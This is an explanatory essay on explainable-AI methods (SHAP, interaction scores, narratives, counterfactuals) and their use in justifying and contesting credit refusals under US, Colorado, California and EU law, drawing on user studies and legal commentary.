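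The method can miss a joint effect that is positive in some coalitions and negative in others, because the effect can average out to zero and fail the test, a risk Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It also puts each feature in only one group, even if the feature interacts with two others for different reasons. And a group's score does not show how its members combine. For the bike rentals, iSHAP grouped season 4, humidity 0.49 and temperature 0.39. Xu and colleagues read this as a dry and relatively warm day for winter. That description is easy to understand, but a reader has to know what is normal for winter to work it out from the three numbers.

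### Drawing an interaction

A heatmap is the usual way to show a two-feature interaction, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the prediction. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed mock-ups of several kinds of explanation to 32 people without technical training. All of them intuitively understood a bar chart of attributions, but only a few could read the heatmap correctly.

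Although participants found the bar chart easy to read, some treated the features as independent of one another, or assumed that changing a high-scoring feature would change their real risk of diabetes. One planned to concentrate on blood sugar because calorie intake had a lower score, even though what people eat affects their blood sugar. Bar charts may therefore lead people to treat related features as independent, a mistake that an interaction plot should prevent.

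Curves seem to work better than heatmaps for showing interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes models that give a feature several curves, each for a stated condition. In a bike-rental model, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commutes, and another for days off, with a single broad peak around midday. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these plots than from heatmaps. This is direct evidence that the way interactions are drawn matters, but the study did not compare either format with a ranked list.

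The curves also belong to a new kind of model, so a lender could not use them to explain its existing model. On 24 datasets, the new models were never less accurate than additive models without interactions, and they matched or beat a competing model with pairwise terms on more than half. The plots are awkward because changing one feature can switch another feature's curve. If temperature has separate curves for day and night, for example, moving the hour past the boundary can make the prediction jump in a way that the hour's own curve doesn't show. A dotted line marks these places.

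*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents interactions in existing models one feature at a time. In a bike-rental example, the tool first plots predicted rentals by hour over all the records, and the curve peaks at rush hour. If the user adds "weekend", a second curve appears for weekend records only, with a peak in the afternoon. Adding "winter" narrows the records again. The plot keeps one horizontal axis however many features the user adds.

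Each curve averages the model's outputs for at least fifty real past cases that resemble the one in question, so the tool never creates impossible inputs. But it has the same weakness as the conditional rule. If a model used temperature and ignored the season, the curve for winter would still be lower, because winter days are colder.

Five machine-learning experts tried the tool and rated its usability 82 out of 100 on average. They all quickly understood the curve for one added feature, but some needed help with the next. An optional view separated the new feature's own effect from its interaction with the earlier ones, the distinction that interaction indices are designed to make. All five struggled with this view, and only three eventually felt they understood it. A loan applicant working alone is unlikely to understand something that experts found difficult even with a tutor present.

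### Does seeing interactions help?

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for more advanced user studies to check whether explanations of interactions are good. There are still few such studies, and most are small.

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced one of the earliest, ACD, which scores words, joins neighbouring words into phrases, and scores the phrases too. In "not very good", it scores "very good" as strongly positive and the whole phrase as negative, so the reader can see where "not" reverses the meaning. As in Archipelago, each score is the group's whole contribution, not only its interaction.

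Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class used the explanations to choose the more accurate of two models. Singh and colleagues had made one model worse by shuffling some of its weights. Each question included one example that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right, so the students could not choose just by checking which model was correct.

On film reviews, the students chose significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients or occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input. But ACD was not significantly better than the same scoring method without the hierarchy. On handwritten digits, all the methods did about equally well. On photographs, ACD was the only method that beat guessing, but its lead over the others could have been due to chance (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15). The study collected only 33 answers per method on each dataset,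 so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

The results for trust were much clearer. The students ranked the four methods by how much each helped them trust a model, and ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three on both reviews and photographs. However, the model had classified every example in this part correctly, so the ranking can't show whether ACD would also have made the students trust a wrong prediction. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) followed the same procedure and asked people to rank explanations by trust.

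These studies measured whether people could read a drawing, choose a model or trust a model. They did not compare the decisions people made with interaction scores to those they made with a ranked list, so the main argument for showing users interactions is still that they describe the model more accurately. That is a good reason to show them to a developer, who can spend time studying a plot and needs to know how the model combines its inputs.

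### What people expect of an explanation

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* draws on philosophy, psychology and social science to describe how people explain things to one another. As Jin and colleagues summarise it, people prefer simple explanations that select a few causes, even if the selection is biased. They also want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they adapt explanations to the listener.

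A ranked list partly does this. It is selective when it stops at the top three features, and it contrasts the applicant with whatever the base value represents. But she probably wants to know why the lender refused her when it approved others, so the average applicant may be the wrong contrast. The list also selects features by the size of their scores, while people tend to mention what is unusual. The experts Kleinau and colleagues consulted wanted to know what was special about the case in front of them. Intensive-care staff made a similar complaint about seeing length of stay on their lists.

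Miller's account gives reasons to expect that people will like context, stories and what-if statements. It gives less reason to expect that these forms will help people reach correct conclusions, because an explanation can be simple, causal and selective but still false.

### Adding context to the scores

In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested two additions to a SHAP explanation of a car insurance price. The first was context: an introduction to how the system works, an insurance expert's notes on why each feature matters, and a card stating that gender played no part in the price. The second, exploration, let people re-sort the features and see what the price would have been with different feature values.

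Eighty people with no expertise in AI or insurance each used one of four versions to advise a fictional customer called Marianne. With the explanation still on screen, they judged 22 statements about, for example, whether a feature had affected her price and whether it would affect another customer's price differently. Then they rated their satisfaction.

| Version | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
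|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Both additions clearly raised satisfaction. Context also raised the number of correct answers by about one, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but exploration did not raise it. The extra text may have given away some of the answers, so the gain from context may not reflect a better understanding of how the model worked. Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them. They also cite an experiment by Cheng and others in which interacting with a model improved understanding but not satisfaction.

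The context did not change the SHAP scores, so it did not make them less faithful. But the expert's notes were about insurance in general, and Bove and colleagues intended them to apply regardless of how a feature affected a particular price. A note might explain that powerful cars cost more to insure, next to a score showing that this customer's powerful car had lowered her price. The reader would then have to decide whether the model was odd or the note irrelevant, and many would probably assume that the model worked the way the expert described.

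### Stories

Users often ask for explanations in words. The experts who tried *XALIGN* could see which features were important but found it harder to understand why the model had made a prediction, particularly when features interacted. They suggested adding a plain-language summary.

Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* added short texts to a table of SHAP values for loan requests, similar to the table in the study of the illusion of explanatory depth. Fixed templates turned the scores into sentences, which appeared when the user pointed at a cell. The interface also showed how each feature's scores varied across past cases and flagged unusual scores, since these often come from interactions between features.

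Several of the 16 participants praised the simple language, and one said the graph would have been hard to understand without it. Eleven believed they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those eleven then predicted the model's outputs better than random guessing. Six of the 16 did worse than guessing, even though participants could see the summary of past cases and Chromik had chosen fairly typical test cases. Some participants found the interactions overwhelming. The study had no group without the texts, so it can't show whether the words helped.

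Language models can write much more fluent text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that turn SHAP scores into stories. In a study of the first, XAIStories, general users found the story more convincing than the SHAP scores alone in 93% of cases. Their measured understanding of the model also tended to improve greatly, but they agreed with its decisions no more often than before. In the second, Explingo, one language model writes the text and another grades it. Its texts did especially well on accuracy and completeness, though they were sometimes too long.

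Grading of this kind can catch a missing feature or a wrong sign, but it is harder to catch a reason that the scores neither support nor contradict. For the first applicant, whose debt relative to income lowered her predicted probability of repayment by 0.15, a language model might write, "Your existing debts take up so much of your income that you would struggle to repay another loan." A banker could well say this, but the attribution shows only that the debt ratio lowered the prediction, and by how much. The language model added the part about struggling to repay. This addition makes the explanation causal, as Miller's account says people prefer, and it is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense without being faithful. Templates cannot add reasons, so they avoid this problem but read like a list.

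Marusich and colleagues tested whether written explanations improve decisions. Each of their 320 participants judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student had passed a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They received a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The two tasks and four forms of advice made eight conditions, with 40 people in each.

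The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The extra reliance did not help because much of it was misplaced. In an unplanned follow-up analysis by Marusich and colleagues, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. When explanations were worded to be extremely persuasive, people followed the AI less often than with neutral ones and took much longer to decide, perhaps because the exaggeration put them off.

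| Shown with the prediction | People who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 24 of 80 |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 |

The differences in this table could be chance. They give no sign, though, that a well-argued explanation helps people to spot the AI's mistakes.

GPT-4o made each prediction itself and then explained it, so these texts were not rewritten attributions, and there were no scores to compare them with. The experiment therefore tests how fluent reasons affect people, whether or not they are the model's actual reasons. The result differs from that of Cohen and colleagues, whose participants did much better on law-school logic questions with an AI's written explanation. Those participants could check the argument against the question, but no one can tell from a student's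 record whether two absences and a moderate family relationship led to a pass.

### What-if statements

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. It fits Miller's account well because it is short and has the contrast built in. Users can also learn from it what the model would do if a feature changed, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed they cannot reliably infer from SHAP scores.

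People seem to look for what-if information even when the explanation offers something else. All five experts who tested FINCH kept changing feature values to see how the prediction moved. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), where the task was to identify birds in photographs, 20 participants found counterfactuals useful for understanding the AI's reasoning at a high level, but were confused when several edits happened at once because they couldn't tell which one had changed the prediction. This is the problem of interactions again, since an effect that depends on a combination of changes can't be attributed to any one of them.

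The evidence on understanding is mixed. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites one study in which showing people several counterfactual examples improved both their measured understanding and their satisfaction. It also cites a study of a decision tree, in which people understood the model best when told why it had made a prediction, and less well when given answers to "why not", "how to" and "what if" questions. In Bove and colleagues' study, the exploration features, which included what-if prices, raised satisfaction but not the number of correct answers.

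Those prices also show that a what-if statement can be faithful to the model but misleading. Marianne's price was €187.22. The display showed that it would have been €143.91 with a Citroën Saxo and €236.81 with a Mercedes, if nothing else changed. But a car's value depends on its make and model, so there may be no Saxo worth the same as her present car. The interface had to include a warning that the example "does not accurately reflect reality".

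Doctors raised a more serious version of this objection in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, by Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026). Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, about a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to warn of worsening heart failure. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule built from two of the values.

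Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. They liked the colours and the quick overview, and ten said the chart matched their own clinical judgement. Ten ranked the rule last, and a common complaint was that it added nothing to what they already knew. Several wanted context with the SHAP chart, such as normal ranges and changes over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single high value.

The counterfactuals took longer to read, and six people at first mistook the three alternatives for one patient's results over time. Some of the suggested changes made no medical sense. One cardiologist said a patient could not survive with the sodium level in the table, and worried that someone might give a transfusion because the table linked higher haemoglobin to lower risk. The most influential value, NT-proBNP, is a blood marker that doctors cannot change directly. The counterfactuals may have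 described the model accurately, but a doctor reads them as treatment suggestions, and the model had learned only which values occur together.

SHAP won the ranking easily, but twelve interviewees said that the counterfactuals helped them to trust the predictions appropriately, compared with eleven for SHAP. Neither figure is evidence that this trust was well placed, because Haas and colleagues collected opinions about a single case and did not test whether anyone could recognise a wrong prediction. A chart that put NT-proBNP first would also have looked right to the interviewees whether or not the model relied on that marker.

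Eight of the 15 wanted more than one kind of explanation. One cardiologist proposed showing the SHAP chart by default and opening the counterfactuals with a click, and Haas and colleagues recommend a similar design. It suits people who have little time for routine cases and more for doubtful ones. It also keeps the default screen short, which may help people understand it as well as save them time. In Bove and colleagues' study, the version with every addition had the highest average satisfaction, but people answered more questions correctly with context alone.

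## Can an attribution justify a decision to the person it affects?

A refused borrower rarely gets to choose between these formats. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give her its specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, in an adverse action notice, usually a short letter. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

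When a lender uses a complex model, attribution scores are an obvious source of reasons for a decision. The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, which features to combine into one reason, and how many reasons to give.

### From scores to reasons

Regulation B's official commentary lets a lender that uses a credit scoring system pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The lender can also use any other method that gives much the same results. On a scorecard that adds up points, both comparisons produce Shapley values under the marginal rule. They differ only in which past applicants supply the values for the absent features.

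The two methods can still lead to different notices. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 165 and an applicant gets 120 (the numbers are invented):

| Factor | Her points | Gap to the average applicant | Gap to applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 10 | −30 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 30 | −25 | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | −18 | −15 |
| Time in current job | 8 | −14 | −5 |
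| Recent credit applications | 12 | −8 | −8 |
| Income | 45 | +5 | +11 |
| Total | 120 | −90 | −49 |

If the lender gives four reasons, the first comparison produces card balances, missed payments, credit history and time in her job. The second puts missed payments first and replaces time in her job with recent credit applications. Both lists describe the scorecard accurately, but the second better explains why the lender refused her and not others, because people who just passed did little better than she did on time in their jobs.

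Grouping matters more when a model has hundreds of features, several of which may measure the same thing. Suppose three features measure how much of her card limits the applicant uses, with scores of −6, −5 and −5, and four unrelated features score −9, −8, −8 and −7. If the lender ranks single features and lists the top four, the notice does not mention card use. If the lender first adds up the scores of related features, card use ranks first with −16.

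Adding up scores afterwards can also give a different result from treating the group as one feature from the start. In the loan example with the extra 6-point effect, the Shapley values of the missed payment and the high balance add up to 34, but treating the two as a single feature gives 33. Broad groups can also obscure the reasons for a decision, because "credit history" could cover a missed payment, a new account or a bankruptcy, and a positive score inside the group can cancel a negative one.

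The limit of four reasons is a convention. The regulation sets no number, but according to the commentary, more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The lender also must not omit a principal reason, which makes it hard to stop at four when the fifth factor counts for nearly as much as the fourth.

A lawful notice can contain much less than the attribution behind it. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. But the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, even if she cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. Regulation B therefore requires the reasons to be faithful to the scoring system, but requires little that would make them useful to the applicant.

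In 2022 the research organisation FinRegLab, working with Stanford researchers, published tests of explanation tools from seven companies, and of open-source tools, on consumer credit models. Some tools reliably identified features behind a model's refusals, but none did best at every task, and the results depended partly on how people set up and used the tools. The products have since changed, but a lender still has to make the choices above, whichever tool it buys.

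### What lenders must tell people now

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, also issued guidance on complex models. In Circular 2022-03 it took the view that a model's complexity did not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which still require specific and accurate reasons and have no exception for models that are hard to explain.

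Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* adds duties of a different kind for decisions made from 1 January 2027 in lending, hiring, housing and several other fields, if an automated system materially influences them. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can find out more, including what types of personal data the company used and where they came from. The person can have incorrect data corrected, but not a prediction or a score, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

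The Colorado act does not require the company to send her a list of principal reasons. But the person who reviews her case must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output and the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the output. So the act gives the reviewer a clearer claim to the top features than it gives the applicant.

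Lenders in Colorado will have to satisfy both sets of rules. A federal notice can serve as the state notice only if it meets the state's requirements, and a bare list of four reasons would not, because it leaves out the system's role. The act requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The Colorado Department of Law published a first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August and an interim draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses will get the final rules too late to prepare. The department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding.

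California's rules for automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states. Californians will be able to ask how a system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, which is closer to asking for an attribution. But the rules apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a loan officer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

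In the European Union, the main source of a borrower's rights is now the revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. As Górski describes it, a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also state her own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

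Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people seriously affected by decisions based on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring systems. They can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the credit directive applies instead for credit scoring. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, but this should therefore make little difference to borrowers.

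It is less clear what a lender must disclose to explain a model's "logic". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses similar wording, and courts have read it differently. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required disclosure of only the weight a system gives each factor across all cases. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought that people should also get the reasons for their own result.

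The Court moved towards requiring explanations of individual decisions in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that explaining the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

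The Court's suggestion describes a what-if statement more than an attribution, and SHAP scores are no safe substitute for one.

### Does the explanation show that the refusal was wrong?

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant a loan and explains why, but she still believes that she would repay it. Unlike someone who only wants a better result next time, she disputes the lender's judgement of her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual explanations will not give her grounds to have the refusal overturned.

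Freiesleben and colleagues judge the lender's decision by the lender's own aims. It wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who they are, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above some threshold, such as 75%. A refusal can be wrong in a strong sense, because the applicant would have repaid, or in a weaker sense, because her true features put her chance above 75% but an error in the lender's model or records put it below. Either mistake about her is a reason to reverse the decision, but a mistake about a similar applicant is not.

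They argue that LIME, counterfactual explanations and a third method called Anchors can reveal only mistakes of that last kind. Take LIME first. An applicant learns that it gives her income a negative weight, so that a higher income would apparently have made approval less likely. She reasonably thinks that this is backwards. If she is right, and LIME's line fits the model well enough, then the model must be wrong somewhere near her case. "Well enough" means

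$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-\hat p)^2\bigr] < w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{income})$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's prediction, $g$ is LIME's line, $w$ is the line's weight on income, and the averages run over altered copies of her case in which the features vary independently. If the model were right about everyone near her, its predictions would never fall as income rose, and a falling line would miss them by at least the amount on the right.

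Yet the model may still be right about her, as in this invented example:

| Income | True chance of repaying | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $38,000 | 60% | 64% |
| $40,000 (hers) | 61% | 61% |
| $42,000 | 62% | 58% |

The model has the direction wrong, but its prediction for her is exact. With a threshold of 75%, it also makes the right decision in all three cases.

A counterfactual explanation also fails to settle whether the decision was justified. Suppose the lender would have approved the applicant if she had earned $200 more. She may object that she should get the same decision as an otherwise identical person who earns that much. Even if she is right, it follows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and that could be the approval. She may also be wrong, because any threshold treats people just above it differently from people just below it.

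Anchors looks for a rule, called an anchor, that nearly always produces the same decision in similar cases, such as "refuse if debts exceed half of income and there is a recent missed payment". A refused applicant might reply with her own rule, such as "anyone with savings larger than the loan should get it". Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the two rules overlap enough, some similar case must have the wrong decision. Their conclusion seems too cautious here. If her rule is sufficient and covers her, the refusal was wrong by their own definition, and she didn't need an anchor to find that out. But it is hard to know that such a rule has no exceptions, since a large debt could outweigh the savings.

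Freiesleben and colleagues do not analyse ordinary Shapley values, the scores lenders are most likely to use. In a footnote, they dismiss one variant, counterfactual Shapley values, because it relies heavily on the model's predictions for cases far from the applicant's. They leave Shapley interactions to later work but expect their main conclusion to hold. That seems likely, because a SHAP score gives an applicant even less information than LIME about how the model behaves close to her case, so it is weaker evidence of a mistake there.

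### Evidence that could overturn it

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would give the lender a reason to change its mind.

Equally accurate models can rely on different features and make different decisions. Suppose the lender retrains its model 20 times, varying only choices it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, and 7 of the models approve the applicant while 13 refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 7 of the 20 models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.

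This is strong evidence that the lender's procedure is unreliable for her, but it doesn't mean there is a 35% chance that her own refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, the model that refused her was one of the 13 that were right. Even if all the models agreed, the decision could still be wrong, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data. The result seems a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

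The refusal may rest on wrong data, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody with the same name. If the applicant can prove the error, and the model approves her once the record is corrected, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model.

An attribution can help her, since she is more likely to check a missed payment if the lender has named it as a reason. But it doesn't show whether the error was decisive. In the first bar chart, the missed payment scored −0.11 and the predicted chance of repayment was 0.58. Adding back the 0.11 gives 0.69, below the 0.75 threshold. But a Shapley value is an average, so the lender has to rerun the model to find out whether correcting the error would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that applicants see all the data used about them and be able to test a limited number of alternative inputs. Applicants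 could then also catch errors in features outside the top four.

A lending model may count an applicant's short time in her job against her without knowing that she left a similar job after ten years for better pay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor never makes more mistakes on average when it has more information, which supports considering such facts. But a lender has no ideal predictor, and usually has no model that includes the new fact. Applicants will also tend to mention only the facts that favour them. Somebody at the bank therefore has to judge how much weight to give the fact.

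Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence, and that a lender that offers only the usual explanations has not done enough. The first claim goes beyond what the Court decided in C-203/22. To comply, lenders would have to train and check several models, answer queries and read submissions, and the queries could expose information they want to keep secret. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this could be a heavy burden, but reply that if a lender can't support a right to contest decisions, perhaps it should not automate them.

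### A lower bar for what-if statements

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, judge counterfactuals somewhat more favorably, partly because they apply a lower standard. They argue that an explanation supports a challenge if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to reverse the decision.

They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to complain even if race was not the main reason for the rejection. He doesn't have to show that he was the best candidate. The argument that explanations reveal only mistakes about similar people does not cover this case, because a decision can accurately predict the outcome and still be unlawful.

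It is hard to get the right counterfactual, because any refusal has many and the company has no incentive to supply one that would embarrass it. The most useful ones for a complaint often concern race, sex or age, alone or in combination. An applicant may have been refused even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. With ten suspect yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

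The simplest of these queries will often be impossible in lending. US law generally forbids lenders to use race or sex to assess applicants, so a compliant model has no such input to change. A postcode could still act as a proxy for race, and checking whether it does requires data on many applicants.

Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to reveal plain errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error if the bank told her that a ratio below some figure would have got her the loan, and her real ratio was already below it. But the bank might just as easily send her a counterfactual about something else. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask if it is correct.

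Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen other complaints. They compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about life changes she would not have thought to mention. The number of questions must be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers also cost money, so counterfactuals lose much of their appeal as a cheap solution.

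The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both argue that people should be able to check their data and question the model themselves, and neither treats a single explanation chosen by the lender as enough.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

Górski doubts that any technical explanation is the right thing to give a consumer. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity that led to the decision. Polish courts are not bound by an expert's opinion, and a court that follows one can't simply write that an expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score likewise has to do more than point to the score.

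(Huang and Grote use "justification" for something else, the case for using a model on a whole population. A lender could have an excellent justification of that kind and still have no good reason for refusing one particular applicant.)

An attribution can still supply a fact that a legal argument needs. The credit directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about the consumer's finances. A refusal letter about an applicant's debts, however well written, would not reveal that the model relied on her social contacts. If an attribution shows this, she has a legal objection to the refusal, even if her contacts predict repayment well.

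The main risk in asking for justifications is that a lender could refuse somebody for one reason and defend the refusal with another that sounds better. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the details of the case and the output of explanation tools. Because language models can present false information as fact, he would add a layer of logical rules to keep the justifications accurate. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people followed an AI more often after reading its reasons but decided no better. This suggests that fluent justifications could discourage applicants from challenging refusals that deserve it.

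A lender's reasons should be open to challenge, just as a higher court can set aside a judgment that was based on bad reasons. The lender can check in advance whether its refusal depends on the reasons it gives. It can improve all the factors named in the notice together, to the level of applicants who just passed, and run the model again. If the applicant still fails, the notice has left out something that was enough to refuse her. In the scorecard example, where the pass mark is 165, improving the factors in the first list of four reasons brings her total to 172, and improving those in the second brings it to 175. If the notice named only her missed payments and short credit history, improving both would bring her total to 155, and she would still not get the loan.
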